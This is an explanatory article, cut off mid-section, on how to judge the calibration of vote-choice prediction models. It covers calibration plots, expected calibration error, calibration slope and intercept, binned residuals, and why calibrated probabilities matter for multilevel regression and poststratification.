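# Calibration of vote-choice predictions: how to read calibration plots, and what good calibration does and does not show

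## What a vote-choice model predicts and what calibration means

A vote-choice model estimates the chance that a voter backs one candidate over another from facts such as the voter's age, income, race, party registration and home address. Campaigns use these models to decide whom to contact first, and political scientists use them to estimate how people vote in groups and places too small for a survey to cover. The predictions should at least be calibrated, meaning that, for example, about 70% of the voters given a 70% chance of backing a candidate do back that candidate. It is easy to read too much into calibration, because a model can be perfectly calibrated and still not help distinguish one candidate's supporters from another's.

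Most vote-choice models predict an outcome with two values, such as 1 for a voter who chose candidate R and 0 for a voter who chose candidate D. Researchers usually drop everyone else from the data, so a predicted probability of 0.70 means a 70% chance of choosing R, given that the voter chose one of the two. Separate models predict whether a person votes at all. For example, *Predicted Probabilities*, a chapter of an online statistics course, gives the first respondent in a Dutch survey a probability of 0.835 of having voted at all.

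Logistic regression is the standard way to turn survey answers into probabilities. In *Logistic regression*, a chapter of their regression textbook, Andrew Gelman and Jennifer Hill apply it to the 1992 American presidential election. They take 1,179 survey respondents who preferred either George Bush, the Republican, or Bill Clinton, the Democrat, leaving out those who preferred Ross Perot or had no opinion, and predict the probability p of preferring Bush from income on a five-point scale. The model computes a weighted sum, −1.40 + 0.33 × income. This sum can be any number, but a probability must lie between 0 and 1, so the model treats the sum as a logit, the logarithm of the odds, log(p/(1−p)). Solving for p gives p = eˣ/(1 + eˣ), where x is the sum. For a voter in the lowest income group, x is −1.07 and p is 0.26. Gelman and Hill get 0.40 for the middle group and 0.55 for the top one.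 They point out that the outcome for a voter in the top group will be 1 (Bush) or 0 (Clinton), never 0.55.

Larger models can also use logistic regression. Ghitza and Gelman (2020), in *Voter Registration Databases and MRP*, fitted one with a dozen grouping factors to 17,424 people who preferred Barack Obama or Mitt Romney in 2012, then applied it to about 191 million registered voters. Other researchers use random forests, which average the results of many decision trees. Calibration is tested the same way whatever the method, because the test needs only the predicted probabilities and the votes.

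Because the ballot is secret, the outcome that a prediction is compared with is normally what a respondent told a survey. American voter files list who has registered and who turned out, but not whom they voted for. Published results reveal a few people's choices, when everyone in a small reporting unit votes the same way. But Kuriwaki, Lewis and Morse (2023), in *Privacy Violations in Election Results*, found that in Maricopa County, Arizona, in 2020, even publishing every individual ballot record would not have revealed any vote choice for 99.83% of voters. Ghitza and Gelman used preferences that people gave to interviewers before election day. Kim and Zilinsky (2022), in *Division Does Not Imply Predictability*, used the votes that respondents reported to the American National Election Studies, a survey series, between 1952 and 2020. Some of these reports are wrong, so the probabilities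 may not hold outside the survey.

Kim and Zilinsky also split each survey 80:20, fitted their models on the larger part and tested them on the smaller. The smaller part is held-out data, meaning voters who played no role in fitting the model. Any flexible model can fit the quirks of the voters in its fitting data and so predict their votes better than it will predict anyone else's. In logistic regression, the usual fitting method also chooses the coefficients so that the predicted probabilities add up exactly to the number of R voters in the fitting data, provided the model has a constant term (like the −1.40 above). The average prediction on the fitting data therefore always equals the base rate, the share of all voters in the data who voted for R. Comparing the two is informative only on held-out voters, where they can differ.

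### One voter's choice and the winner of an election

A voter's predicted probability of choosing R is about one person's vote, but it is easy to confuse with the number in a pre-election forecast ("R has a 70% chance of winning"), which is about the result of an election. The two are connected because adding up the predicted probabilities over the whole electorate gives an estimate of R's vote. Multilevel regression and poststratification (MRP), the method in Ghitza and Gelman's title, models votes from a survey and then does this sum.

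An expected vote share does not by itself give the chance of winning, which also depends on how much error voters share. Suppose every voter in a large electorate has a 0.52 probability of backing R. If the voters' choices were independent of one another, R would be almost certain to win, because random variation in the vote share nearly vanishes across millions of people. Real models make errors that many voters share, for instance because R's supporters were less willing to answer the survey. If the shared error in R's vote share follows a bell curve centered on zero with a standard deviation of two percentage points, R's chance of winning is about 84%. The voters' probabilities are the same in both cases, so checking the calibration of the 0.52 does not test the assumption about shared error that makes the chances of winning differ.

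The two kinds of prediction also differ in how soon anyone can check them. A survey covers thousands of voters at once, while a presidential election produces one winner every four years. *Assessing the Reliability of Probabilistic US Presidential Election Forecasts May Take Decades* (Grimmer, Knox and Westwood, 2024) calculates how long it takes to check election forecasts. A forecaster who calls 75% of elections correctly needs 24 of them, or 96 years, to have a 95% chance of a better record than a pundit who flips a coin. In another of the paper's simulations, R's true chance of winning is always 0.89, and a forecaster who always gives exactly that figure needs 2,588 years to reliably outperform a rival with 85% skill.

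State results don't make up for having few elections, because errors in different states tend to go the same way in the same year. Grimmer and colleagues show that when errors are correlated, adding more places within one election reduces only part of the uncertainty about a method's accuracy, and reducing the rest requires more elections. This also applies to voter-level models, though it matters less often. A calibration check on 10,000 voters from one election is a good test of the model in that election, but it is only one data point about how the model will do in the next.

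### The definition

The usual illustration of calibration comes from weather forecasting. Dawid, in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, a 1982 paper, considers all the days on which a forecaster puts the chance of rain at 30%, and calls the forecaster well calibrated if in the long run it rains on 30% of them, and likewise for every other figure the forecaster uses. For votes, let Y be the outcome, 1 for R and 0 for D. A model is calibrated if

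P(Y = 1 | prediction = p) = p, for every p that the model assigns.

The left side is the share of R voters among people whose predicted probability is p. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues, 2023) uses the same condition for any yes-or-no event, such as solar flares or loan defaults.

Calibration requires predictions to match observed frequencies for every p. In *On Individual Risk*, Dawid (2014) distinguishes this condition from a weaker one he calls overall calibration, which requires only that the average prediction match the overall frequency. Overall calibration is only a sanity check, because a model can pass it while giving half of its voters probabilities that are far too high and the other half probabilities that are equally far too low.

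Calibration is defined for groups of voters. If a voter with a 0.70 predicted probability of voting R votes D, the prediction wasn't necessarily wrong, since three in ten such voters are expected to vote D. If the voter picks R, that doesn't confirm 0.70 either, because 0.60 or 0.95 would have fitted just as well. One voter can refute only a prediction of 0 or 1. Any prediction in between is a claim about all the voters who share it, so testing it takes a group.

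Calibration gives no support for the idea that each voter in the 0.70 group has a real, personal 70% chance of backing R, which the model has measured. Dawid's tests compare predictions with outcomes and do not assume that any "true probability" exists. *Does calibration mean what they say it means* (2024), which is about risk scores and fairness between groups, calls it a familiar fallacy to assume that a fact about a group bears on one person's probability merely because that person can be classified as a member. Everyone belongs to many groups, and the frequencies in those groups differ. Philosophers call this the reference class problem, and it has no general solution.

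### Four models of the same thousand voters

Suppose 500 of 1,000 voters vote for R, so the base rate is 0.50. Four models each assign every voter a probability of voting for R.

| Model | Voters | Predicted probability | Voted R | Observed frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 0.50 | 500 | 0.50 |
| B | 500 | 0.36 | 180 | 0.36 |
| B | 500 | 0.64 | 320 | 0.64 |
| C | 450 | 0.04 | 18 | 0.04 |
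| C | 100 | 0.50 | 50 | 0.50 |
| C | 450 | 0.96 | 432 | 0.96 |
| D | 500 | 0.15 | 180 | 0.36 |
| D | 500 | 0.85 | 320 | 0.64 |

We can check calibration here by counting. Model A gives everyone 0.50, and 500/1,000 = 0.50. Model B has two groups, with 180/500 = 0.36 and 320/500 = 0.64. Model C has three, with 18/450 = 0.04, 50/100 = 0.50 and 432/450 = 0.96. The third and fifth columns agree in every row for A, B and C, so all three models are perfectly calibrated.

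Model D splits the voters into the same two halves as B but assigns them more extreme probabilities. Of the voters at 0.85, only 64% choose R, and of the voters at 0.15, 36% do. D is overconfident, with every prediction 21 percentage points too close to 0 or 1. Its average prediction is still (0.15 + 0.85)/2 = 0.50, the same as the base rate, so D passes the overall check, and the miscalibration appears only when each p is checked separately.

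A and C are both calibrated even though their predictions differ widely, because A's vaguer prediction is an average of C's sharper ones. A gives every voter 0.50, while C's predictions for the same voters range from 0.04 to 0.96 and average exactly 0.50. C uses information that A does not, and the two do not contradict each other. Dawid gives a nearly identical example about weather, where it rains on half of all days. One forecaster says 50% every evening, another has a crystal ball and always correctly says 0% or 100%, and both are calibrated.

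A voter also has no single correct probability for a calibrated model to find. C puts 432 of the 500 R voters at 0.96, and B puts 320 of them at 0.64, so at least 252 voters are in both groups. Depending on the model, each of these voters has a predicted probability of 0.50, 0.64 or 0.96, and all three models are perfectly calibrated.

Models A, B and C differ in how much they help predict individual votes. Someone who guesses R when the probability is above 0.50, guesses D when it is below, and flips a coin when it is exactly 0.50 will be correct, on average, for 500 voters with Model A, 640 with B and 914 with C. The 1992 income model is much closer to B than to C, since all its predictions are between 0.26 and 0.55. It is far less clear how much this difference should count in judging a model, and which measure to use.

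Dimitriadis and colleagues quote a remark that some researchers want one measure of overall performance while others want a separate measure for each aspect. They agree with the second group, and recommend one graph for calibration, one for discrimination (how well the predictions separate R voters from D voters) and one for both together. But anyone choosing a model needs to know which of these to put first, and people have given three answers.

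One approach is to put calibration first. D's predictions for its upper 500 voters add up to 425 votes for R, but the actual count is 320. On this view, sorting voters well does not make up for poor calibration, so we rule out D and then choose among A, B and C.

The second answer is to put discrimination first, usually as measured by AUC, the chance that a random R voter has a higher predicted probability than a random D voter. By this standard A is worthless, C is excellent, and B and D are equally good because they rank voters in the same order. People who hold this view can add that D is easy to fix, since changing 0.85 to 0.64 and 0.15 to 0.36 turns it into B, while no such relabelling would turn A into C.

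The third is to use a single score that covers both, most often the Brier score, which is the mean squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome. It penalizes D for exaggerating and A for treating everyone alike, and the model with the lowest score ranks best.

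## How a binned calibration plot is built and how to read it

The four models above use at most three different probabilities each, so checking their calibration takes a few divisions. A real vote-choice model combines many facts about each voter and rarely gives two voters exactly the same probability, so there are no ready-made groups to check. The usual solution is to pool voters with similar predictions into a bin, then compare the bin's average prediction with the share of its voters who chose R. Dimitriadis and colleagues call this "binning and counting". A calibration plot shows the comparison for each bin as one point.

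### Origins in weather forecasting

The plot comes from meteorology, where it is called the reliability diagram. Wilks, in *Probability Forecasting, Quantitative Decision Modeling, and the Economic Value of Forecasts*, suggests that a 1920 article by Hallenbeck may have been the first to describe modern probability forecasts, which attach a number to a clearly defined event. Hallenbeck checked rain forecasts with a table of ten bins. Xenopoulos, Rulff and colleagues (2022), in *Calibrate*, describe the reliability diagram as that table redrawn as a line, and note that many researchers still use ten bins or fewer.

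Weather forecasters were drawing calibration plots by the 1960s. The US Weather Bureau began issuing rain probabilities nationwide in 1965, and Diemer (1965) wrote *Some Notes on Probability Forecasting* to persuade its staff that they could do this well. One of its graphs covers four years of forecasts from Salt Lake City, with the number of forecasts printed beside each point. Forecasts of 20% or less matched the observed frequency of rain best. Above 20%, the forecast probabilities were higher than the observed frequencies, and the gap grew as the probability rose. Researchers now tend to cite Murphy and Winkler (1977), *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature*, for the diagram.

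Forecasters picked their probabilities from a short list of round figures (0, 2, 5, 10, 20% and so on), so they didn't have to choose bins the way anyone with a vote-choice model does.

### Building the plot

A binned calibration plot is built from a list of held-out voters, with the predicted probability and the vote (1 for R, 0 for D) for each. In the tutorial *Calibration Plots*, Park (2025) fits models to 10,000 respondents from the General Social Survey of American opinion and draws the plots from the others.

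The next step is to sort the voters by predicted probability and cut the list into bins. Equal-width bins cover probability ranges of equal length, such as 0 to 0.1 and 0.1 to 0.2. A common rule puts a voter at exactly 0.1 in the upper bin. Equal-count bins hold the same number of voters, such as the lowest 100 predictions out of 1,000, then the next 100.

Equal-width bins are easy to read, but some may be nearly empty. A model with party registration among its predictors might put most voters below 0.2 or above 0.8 and leave only twenty around 0.5. Equal-count bins avoid tiny groups, though the middle bin might then stretch from 0.35 to 0.65. Analysts can also set the edges by hand. *Diagnostic Verification of the Climate Prediction Center Long-Lead Outlooks, 1995–98* (Wilks, 2000) evaluates American forecasts of whether a coming month or season would be unusually cool, warm, dry or wet.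 It uses 15 bins, with a narrower one around the probability 1/3 because forecasters gave that probability far more often than any other.

More bins give more detail and more noise. With 1,000 voters in ten bins of 100, the observed frequency in a bin near 0.5 has a standard error of 5 percentage points. With 100 bins of 10, it is 16 points, and the plot is mostly noise. Park draws the same plots with 5, 10, 20 and 100 bins, and the intervals around the points widen as bins are added. The choice of bins can also change how well calibrated a model looks.

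Each bin becomes one point on the plot. The point's horizontal position is the bin's mean prediction, which is the sum of its voters' predicted probabilities divided by the number of voters. Its height is the observed frequency, which is the number of R voters in the bin divided by the number of all voters in the bin.

Some plots place each point at the bin's midpoint instead of its mean prediction. *Probability Verification*, an online tool from the American weather agency NOAA, labels its 10% bins 5%, 15% and so on up to 95%. The midpoint is convenient, but it can make a perfectly calibrated model look miscalibrated. Suppose the bin from 0.8 to 1 holds 100 voters at 0.84 and 300 at 0.96. If the model is calibrated, about 84 of the first group and 288 of the second will choose R, which is 372 out of 400, or 0.93. The mean prediction is also 0.93, so a point drawn there sits on the diagonal.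 A point drawn at the midpoint, 0.90, sits three percentage points above it. If the predictions match the frequencies at every probability within the bin, the mean prediction must match the bin's overall frequency, but the midpoint may not. Midpoints are most misleading in wide bins and near 0 and 1, where predictions tend to bunch at one side.

The plot also has a 45-degree line on which predicted and observed values are equal. A point above it means more people in the bin voted for R than the model predicted, and a point below it means fewer did.

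A finite group will almost never land exactly on the diagonal, so the plot needs to show how far chance alone can move a point. Bröcker and Smith (2006), in *Increasing the Reliability of Reliability Diagrams*, introduced consistency bars to do this. To draw a bar, the analyst assumes that the model is calibrated, simulates a vote for each voter in the bin, R with the probability that the model predicted, and records the share of R votes. After a thousand repetitions, the bar is the range that contains 95% of the simulated shares. If the observed frequency falls outside it, chance is an unlikely explanation. For a bin of n voters with mean prediction p, the bar extends approximately 1.96 × √(p(1−p)/n) either side of the diagonal.

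Park and many others instead draw confidence intervals, which surround the observed frequency and use it in place of p in the formula. Dimitriadis and colleagues explain that a consistency bar shows what a calibrated model could produce, while a confidence interval shows which true frequencies are compatible with the votes. The two usually lead to the same conclusion, but a reader should check which one a plot uses. Dimitriadis and colleagues also caution that both depend on the cases being independent, or at least exchangeable (meaning their order carries no information). If a survey interviews several people in each neighborhood, and neighbors vote alike, the real uncertainty is larger than the bars suggest.

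The last element is a histogram of the predicted probabilities, usually below the plot or in a corner. Xenopoulos and colleagues note that two diagrams can look identical but have very different calibration errors, because a point looks the same whether it represents 5,000 voters or 20. Some authors instead vary the size of the points to show the counts. Wilks varied the thickness of the lines between points and left out any point based on fewer than ten forecasts.

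The histogram also shows how far the predictions spread, which can vary a lot even between models of the same type. Park fits a random forest to the same respondents and predictors in two programming languages, with tuned settings in one and mostly default settings in the other. For the nine test respondents who appear in both printed lists of predictions, one forest gives probabilities between 0.41 and 0.58, and the other gives probabilities between 0.26 and 0.97.

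### A worked example

Take 1,000 held-out voters and a model whose predictions fall into five equal-width bins. The numbers are invented.

| Bin | Voters | Mean prediction | Expected R votes | Actual R votes | Observed frequency | Gap | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 250 | 0.12 | 30.0 | 45 | 0.180 | +0.060 | 0.021 |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 200 | 0.30 | 60.0 | 68 | 0.340 | +0.040 | 0.032 |
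| 0.4 to 0.6 | 150 | 0.50 | 75.0 | 75 | 0.500 | 0 | 0.041 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 180 | 0.70 | 126.0 | 119 | 0.661 | −0.039 | 0.034 |
| 0.8 to 1 | 220 | 0.89 | 195.8 | 183 | 0.832 | −0.058 | 0.021 |
| All | 1,000 | 0.487 | 486.8 | 490 | 0.490 | +0.003 | 0.013 |

The expected number of R votes is the number of voters, n, times the mean prediction, p. The gap is the observed frequency minus the mean prediction. The standard error, √(p(1−p)/n), is how much the observed frequency would typically vary if the model were calibrated.

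In the plot, the two lowest bins lie above the diagonal, the middle bin lies on it, and the two highest lie below it. This means the model is overconfident, because voters with predicted probabilities near 0 choose R more often than predicted, and voters with predicted probabilities near 1 choose R less often. A campaign that took the predictions at face value would expect about 24 of the 220 people in the top bin to be D voters, but 37 are.

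The gaps in the second and fourth bins could be chance. They are 1.2 and 1.1 standard errors, and gaps of that size are common with a calibrated model. The gaps in the end bins are 2.9 and 2.8 standard errors, and either alone would be surprising if the model were calibrated. The consistency bar for the lowest bin runs from 0.08 to 0.16, and the observed value of 0.18 is above it.

We can judge all five gaps together by dividing each by its standard error, squaring the results and adding them, which gives about 19. For a calibrated model, the total would average 5 and reach 19 about once in 500 tries. The Hosmer–Lemeshow test is based on this idea. *Graphical assessment of internal and external calibration of logistic regression models* (Austin and Steyerberg, 2013) describes its usual form, with ten groups of about equal size.

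The model's predicted total, by contrast, is accurate: it predicts 487 R votes and there are 490, a difference of a quarter of a standard error. The predictions are 23 R votes too low in the two lowest bins and about 20 too high in the two highest, and these errors nearly cancel. The model is therefore good enough for estimating the overall vote share, but not for deciding which voters are safe.

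It is often convenient to have a single number for the distance from the diagonal, and the most popular is the expected calibration error. *On the Usefulness of the Fit-on-the-Test View on Evaluating Calibration of Classifiers* (2022) attributes it to Naeini and colleagues (2015). The measure is the average size of the gap, ignoring its sign and weighting each bin by its share of the voters:

expected calibration error = Σ (bin's voters / all voters) × |observed frequency − mean prediction|

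The expected calibration error here is 0.25 × 0.060 + 0.20 × 0.040 + 0.15 × 0 + 0.18 × 0.039 + 0.22 × 0.058, or about 0.043. On average, then, the prediction for a voter's bin is off by about four percentage points. Model D, one of the four earlier models, has an expected calibration error of 0.21. The maximum calibration error is the largest gap in any bin, 0.060 in this example.

Even a perfectly calibrated model would score above zero, because chance moves every point a little and the formula counts every movement as error. With these bins and this many voters, a calibrated model would average about 0.023, so the example's 0.043 is about twice what chance alone would produce. With only 100 voters, 0.043 would be no evidence of miscalibration. The measure also ignores signs, so it gives the same score to a model that predicts 4.3 points too low in every bin, even though that model would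 get the vote share wrong by 4.3 points and this one gets it almost exactly right. It also misses errors in opposite directions within a bin, because they cancel when the bin is averaged.

### The shapes to look for

When the intervals show that the points are too far from the diagonal for chance to explain, the pattern of the points usually suggests what is wrong with the predictions. The table uses the same five mean predictions as the example and lists the observed frequencies that would produce each pattern.

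| Mean prediction | 0.12 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.89 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shifted up | 0.17 | 0.39 | 0.60 | 0.78 | 0.92 |
| Too flat | 0.27 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.74 |
| Too steep | 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.50 | 0.78 | 0.96 |
| No relation | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.49 |

When the whole curve lies on one side of the diagonal, the predictions are biased toward one candidate throughout. A curve above the diagonal means the model underestimates R's support everywhere, though the gap shrinks near 0 and 1, where there is less room for it. In the long-range weather forecasts that Wilks checked, warm outcomes happened 10 to 14 percentage points more often than predicted. The forecasters had worked from the climate of 1961–90, and 1995–98 was warmer. A vote-choice model makes the same kind of error if the country swings toward R after the survey used to build it.

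A curve that is too flat crosses the diagonal from above to below as the predictions rise. The observed frequencies vary less than the predictions, so the model is overconfident, as in the worked example. The usual cause is overfitting, since held-out voters don't share the quirks of the fitting data and are more alike than the model predicts. Wilks found this pattern in the monthly rain and snow forecasts. Straight lines through the points had slopes of 0.62 for dry months and 0.44 for wet ones, while perfect calibration would give a slope of 1.

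A curve that is too steep crosses the diagonal from below to above, which means the model is underconfident. For example, voters given a 0.70 probability of choosing R do so 78% of the time, so the predictions are too close to the base rate. The guide to CalibrationCurves, a package for the R programming language, links this shape to underfitting and describes it as less common than a curve that is too flat. Cautious human forecasters can also produce it. For forecasts of warm seasons two to four months ahead, Wilks found a slope of 2.16 and concluded that the forecasters could justifiably have given much more extreme probabilities.

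If the curve is nearly horizontal, people with a predicted probability of 0.12 choose R about as often as people with 0.89, so the predictions carry almost no information about the votes. Seasonal forecasts of dry weather were close to this. Their slope was 0.35 at the shortest range and negative at longer ranges, and Wilks judged them not useful overall.

The easiest pattern to mistake for success is a cluster of points near the base rate. The points all lie on the diagonal but cover only a short stretch of it, say from 0.44 to 0.54. The model is well calibrated, but it gives nearly everyone the same probability, like model A earlier. The histogram shows this as one tall spike with little on either side. If there is no histogram, readers can check the axis ranges, because plotting software often zooms in on the data and can make a small cluster look as if it spans the full diagonal.

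People use "overconfident" and "underconfident" in two ways. Park calls any point below the diagonal overconfident and any point above it underconfident. That makes sense for one-sided events such as rain, but a vote has two sides. A voter with a 0.12 predicted probability of choosing R has a 0.88 predicted probability of choosing D. If 18% of such voters choose R, the point is above the diagonal because the model was too sure of D. Swapping the labels R and D rotates the plot by 180 degrees and moves that point below the diagonal, but whether we call the model overconfident should not depend on the labels.

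Many machine-learning papers avoid this problem by plotting the probability of the outcome the model predicts, so with two outcomes the horizontal axis runs only from 0.5 to 1. *Estimating Expected Calibration Errors* (2021) describes this version, which compares that probability with the share of correct predictions. Points below the diagonal then do indicate overconfidence. But this folded plot can hide a partisan error in vote predictions. Suppose a model gives equal numbers of voters a 0.25 and a 0.75 probability of choosing R, and 20% of the first group and 70% of the second choose R. The model overestimates support for R by five points in both groups. On the folded plot, both groups fall at 0.75, and the model's predictions are right for 80% of the first and 70% of the second. The average is 75%, so the point lands exactly on the diagonal. The unfolded plot is better for vote-choice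 models because it would show both errors.

### The calibration intercept and slope

Two numbers can summarize the shifted, flat and steep shapes without any bins. They come from fitting a second, very small logistic regression to the held-out voters, with the actual vote as the outcome and the logit of the predicted probability as the only predictor:

logit(chance of voting R) = a + b × logit(predicted probability)

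If the model is calibrated, the best fit has a = 0 and b = 1, which leaves the predictions unchanged. The calibration slope is b. A slope below 1 indicates overconfidence, because the logits must shrink toward zero to match the votes, and a slope above 1 indicates underconfidence. Austin and Steyerberg trace the approach to the statistician Cox.

The calibration intercept measures whether the predictions are too low or too high on average. It is the value of a fitted with b fixed at 1. A positive value means the model underestimates R overall, and a negative value means it overestimates R. If b is fitted too, a is instead the logit of R's actual support among voters with a predicted probability of 0.50, who may be a small and unusual group.

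In the table of shapes, the row that shifts up has an intercept of 0.4 and a slope of 1. The flat row has a slope of 0.5, the steep row 1.5 and the last row 0, and all three have intercepts close to 0. For the worked example, using the five bin means, the intercept is 0.02 and the slope 0.77, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.66 to 0.87 for the slope. So the logits are about 30% too large. A voter at 0.89 has a logit of 2.09, and 0.77 × 2.09 = 1.61, which converts back to a probability of 0.83, the observed frequency in the top bin. (Platt scaling, a common kind of recalibration, uses the same equation to correct a model's predictions.)

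The guide to CalibrationCurves fits a logistic regression to 1,000 simulated cases and tests it on 500 new ones from the same process. The calibration slope is 0.82 (interval 0.67 to 0.98) and the intercept is 0.22 (interval just above 0 to 0.44). Even with the right kind of model and no change in the population, the predictions on new cases were somewhat too extreme and too low on average. The intervals are wide because 500 cases are too few to estimate the slope and intercept precisely.

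Slopes from different sources may not be comparable. Wilks fitted straight lines to the points on the plot, so his slopes are on the probability scale, where the worked example has a slope of 0.84 instead of 0.77. Slopes on the two scales are nearly always on the same side of 1.

An intercept of 0 and a slope of 1 are necessary for calibration but don't guarantee it, because a curve can run above the diagonal in some places and below it in others, and these deviations can cancel out in the fit. When every voter has the same predicted probability, as in model A, there is no slope to estimate.

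### Smoothed curves and binned residuals

A smoothed curve can show such waves without bins. The usual method is loess, which estimates the observed frequency at each predicted probability from the voters with the nearest predictions, giving the closest ones the most weight. Austin and Steyerberg tested loess curves in simulations with samples of 500, 1,000 and 10,000. The curves could show that a model had omitted moderate curvature or a fairly strong interaction between two predictors. They were worse at showing that the logistic function itself was the wrong shape. The patterns were clearer in larger samples and when the outcome was more common.

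Smoothing requires choosing how wide a neighborhood to use instead of choosing bins. Austin and Steyerberg found that R's default setting, which uses three-quarters of the data at a time, worked well. The ends of a smoothed curve are unreliable because they have neighbors on only one side. In the CalibrationCurves example, the curve at a predicted probability of 0.006 is at 0.05, with a band from 0 to 0.18.

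Political scientists often see the same information in a binned residual plot, which Gelman and Hill recommend in the chapter that contains the 1992 Bush model. A residual is the vote minus the predicted probability, so at a prediction of 0.70, an R voter has a residual of 0.30 and a D voter has a residual of −0.70. The plot shows each bin's average residual against its mean prediction. The average residual equals the observed frequency minus the mean prediction, which is the gap column of the worked example (+0.060, +0.040, 0, −0.039 and −0.058). The diagonal becomes a horizontal line at zero, and overconfidence makes the points slope downward from left to right.

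A gap of six percentage points is easy to miss on a calibration plot with axes from 0 to 1. It is easier to see on a residual plot with an axis from −0.1 to 0.1, where the point lies more than halfway from zero to the edge. Lines at two standard errors either side of zero serve as consistency bars. In the example, these lines are at ±0.041 for the lowest bin and ±0.042 for the highest, and the points for both bins fall outside them.

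Binned residual plots also tend to use many more bins. A common rule of thumb sets the number of bins to the square root of the number of voters, so 1,000 voters would make 31 bins of about 32 people. Each point is then noisy, and one or two of the 31 should fall outside the lines even if the model is perfectly calibrated. The horizontal axis can also be age or income instead of the predicted probability, which shows whether the model is too favorable to R among the young or the rich.

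## The case for putting calibration first

In his 2012 book *The Signal and the Noise*, the American election forecaster Nate Silver calls calibration one of the most important tests of a forecast and adds, "I would argue that it is the single most important one." Like Dawid, he uses a rain forecaster as his example, though Silver's puts the chance of rain at 40%.

The statistician Larry Wasserman took this as proof that Silver was a frequentist, someone who treats a probability as a long-run frequency. Bayesians treat a probability as a degree of belief given the evidence. Gelman, who is a Bayesian, disagreed with Wasserman in a 2012 blog post, *Yes, checking calibration of probability forecasts is part of Bayesian statistics*. A Bayesian prediction for a voter is the expected vote given the data, p̂ = E(y | data), where y is 1 for R and 0 for D. If the model's assumptions are right, then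 E(y | p̂) = p̂, which is the definition of calibration. If the average vote among people with the same p̂ differs from p̂ by more than chance can explain, at least one assumption is wrong. Gelman also notes that precision matters as well as calibration.

Ebanks, Katz and King (2023), in *If a Statistical Model Predicts That Common Events Should Occur Only Once*, apply this test to political science's standard model of congressional elections. The model assumes that district results vary around their expected values along a bell curve, which makes big upsets nearly impossible. Events that should occur once in 10,000 elections under this model happen almost every year. In 2006, for example, the Republican Tom DeLay resigned in a Texas district that he regularly won by 35 points or more. It was too late to put another Republican on the ballot, and a Democrat won. Ebanks and his coauthors built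 a new model that allows for more surprises and checked its probabilities against 14,710 district elections between 1954 and 2020. They have little interest in forecasting for its own sake, but argue that a model that predicts elections this badly should not be trusted on questions that are harder to check, such as what causes election results.

A calibration test on a handful of outcomes can reveal only extreme errors. Gelman, Hullman and colleagues (2020), in *Information, incentives, and goals in election forecasts*, calculate that for ten independent events forecast at 0.7, any success rate between about 0.5 and 0.9 would be consistent with calibration. For 10,000 voters each forecast at 0.7, an observed frequency of 0.68 would be strong evidence of miscalibration.

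### Calibrated probabilities add up

The argument that suits votes best is that calibrated probabilities add up to the right totals. If 500 voters each have a predicted probability of 0.36 and the model is calibrated, we should expect 0.36 × 500 = 180 of them to vote for R, regardless of which 180 they are. The same holds at every other probability, so adding up the predictions in any band of scores gives the expected number of R votes there, and dividing by the number of voters in the band gives R's expected share.

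Models A, B and C, all calibrated for the same thousand voters, each predict a total of 500 votes for R, which is the actual number. The totals differ only in precision. If voters choose independently, the standard deviation of R's total is √Σp(1−p), which is 15.8 votes for A and 7.7 for C. This difference hardly matters in a large electorate. For a million voters who all have a prediction of 0.50, the standard deviation is 500 votes, or 0.05% of the electorate. Errors that many voters share are a far bigger worry for a pollster.

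Another way to estimate a vote total is to assign each voter to the likelier candidate and count. In a county where everyone has a 0.60 predicted probability of voting for R, this gives R every vote. Even accurate labels can produce a bad total. Suppose a model labels 90% of R voters and 90% of D voters correctly, and 200 of 1,000 people vote for R. The model labels 180 R voters and 80 D voters as R, so it estimates R's share at 26% instead of 20%. *A Method of Automated Nonparametric Content Analysis for Social Science* (Hopkins and King, 2010) raised this problem for researchers who sort documents by computer. Most methods are designed to classify each document correctly, while social scientists usually want the proportion in each category.

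Wu and Resnick (2024), in *Calibrate-Extrapolate*, tested the adding-up argument in simulations. Their running example is a social media platform estimating what share of its users are registered Republicans, using software that scores each user's writing from 0 to 1. In one pair of simulations, the true share was 20%. Adding up the raw, uncalibrated scores gave 40% with a strong classifier and 35% with a weak one. After they recalibrated the scores on a sample of up to 2,000 cases with known answers, adding them up gave 20.4% with the strong classifier and 19.7% with the weak one. The weak classifier's estimate was less certain, with an interval about three points wide instead of one.

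When Wu and Resnick raised the true share of Republicans from 20% to 60% and kept the old recalibration, the strong classifier's estimate was 52.6%, but the weak one's was only 23.9%. In this simulation, being a Republican affects what people write, so adding Republicans raises their share at every score and the old calibration no longer holds. In another simulation, where the share at each score stayed fixed and only the mix of scores changed, the weak classifier's estimate was 33.3% against a true 33.4%. So a pollster can get an accurate estimate without good discrimination if the calibration carries over from the survey to the electorate, but if it doesn't, poor discrimination makes the error larger.

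Research on documents also supports this. *Measuring Human Values in Text With Classifiers* (2026) reviews the research and reports that averaging calibrated probabilities gave better estimates of proportions than corrected counts did when the labels were readers' judgments of a text. But other researchers found that such averages are biased when the base rate shifts.

### Multilevel regression and poststratification

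MRP, the method that estimates votes from a survey and adds them up over the electorate, relies on this argument. Suppose R has the support of 40% of a state's college graduates and 60% of everyone else. If 70% of the survey's respondents are graduates, the raw survey puts R at 0.7 × 0.40 + 0.3 × 0.60 = 46%. But if only 40% of the state's voters are graduates, the right figure is 0.4 × 0.40 + 0.6 × 0.60 = 52%. MRP's last step, poststratification, corrects for this by applying the predicted probabilities to the actual mix of voters. The survey therefore doesn't have to match the electorate in education, but the probabilities have to be right on average for graduates and for everyone else.

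Real applications divide people by many characteristics at once, which leaves most groups with few respondents or none. The regression is multilevel so that it can pull the estimate for a small group toward what the group's broader characteristics predict, more strongly when the group has fewer respondents. *Locally Equivalent Weights for Multilevel Regression and Poststratification* (2026) reruns a standard teaching example by Kastellec, Lax and Phillips, who estimated support for same-sex marriage in each American state from five national polls taken in 2004. Their model uses race, sex, age, education, state and region, plus each state's religious makeup and its vote for John Kerry, the Democratic presidential candidate that year. Census data give the number of people of each kind in each state.

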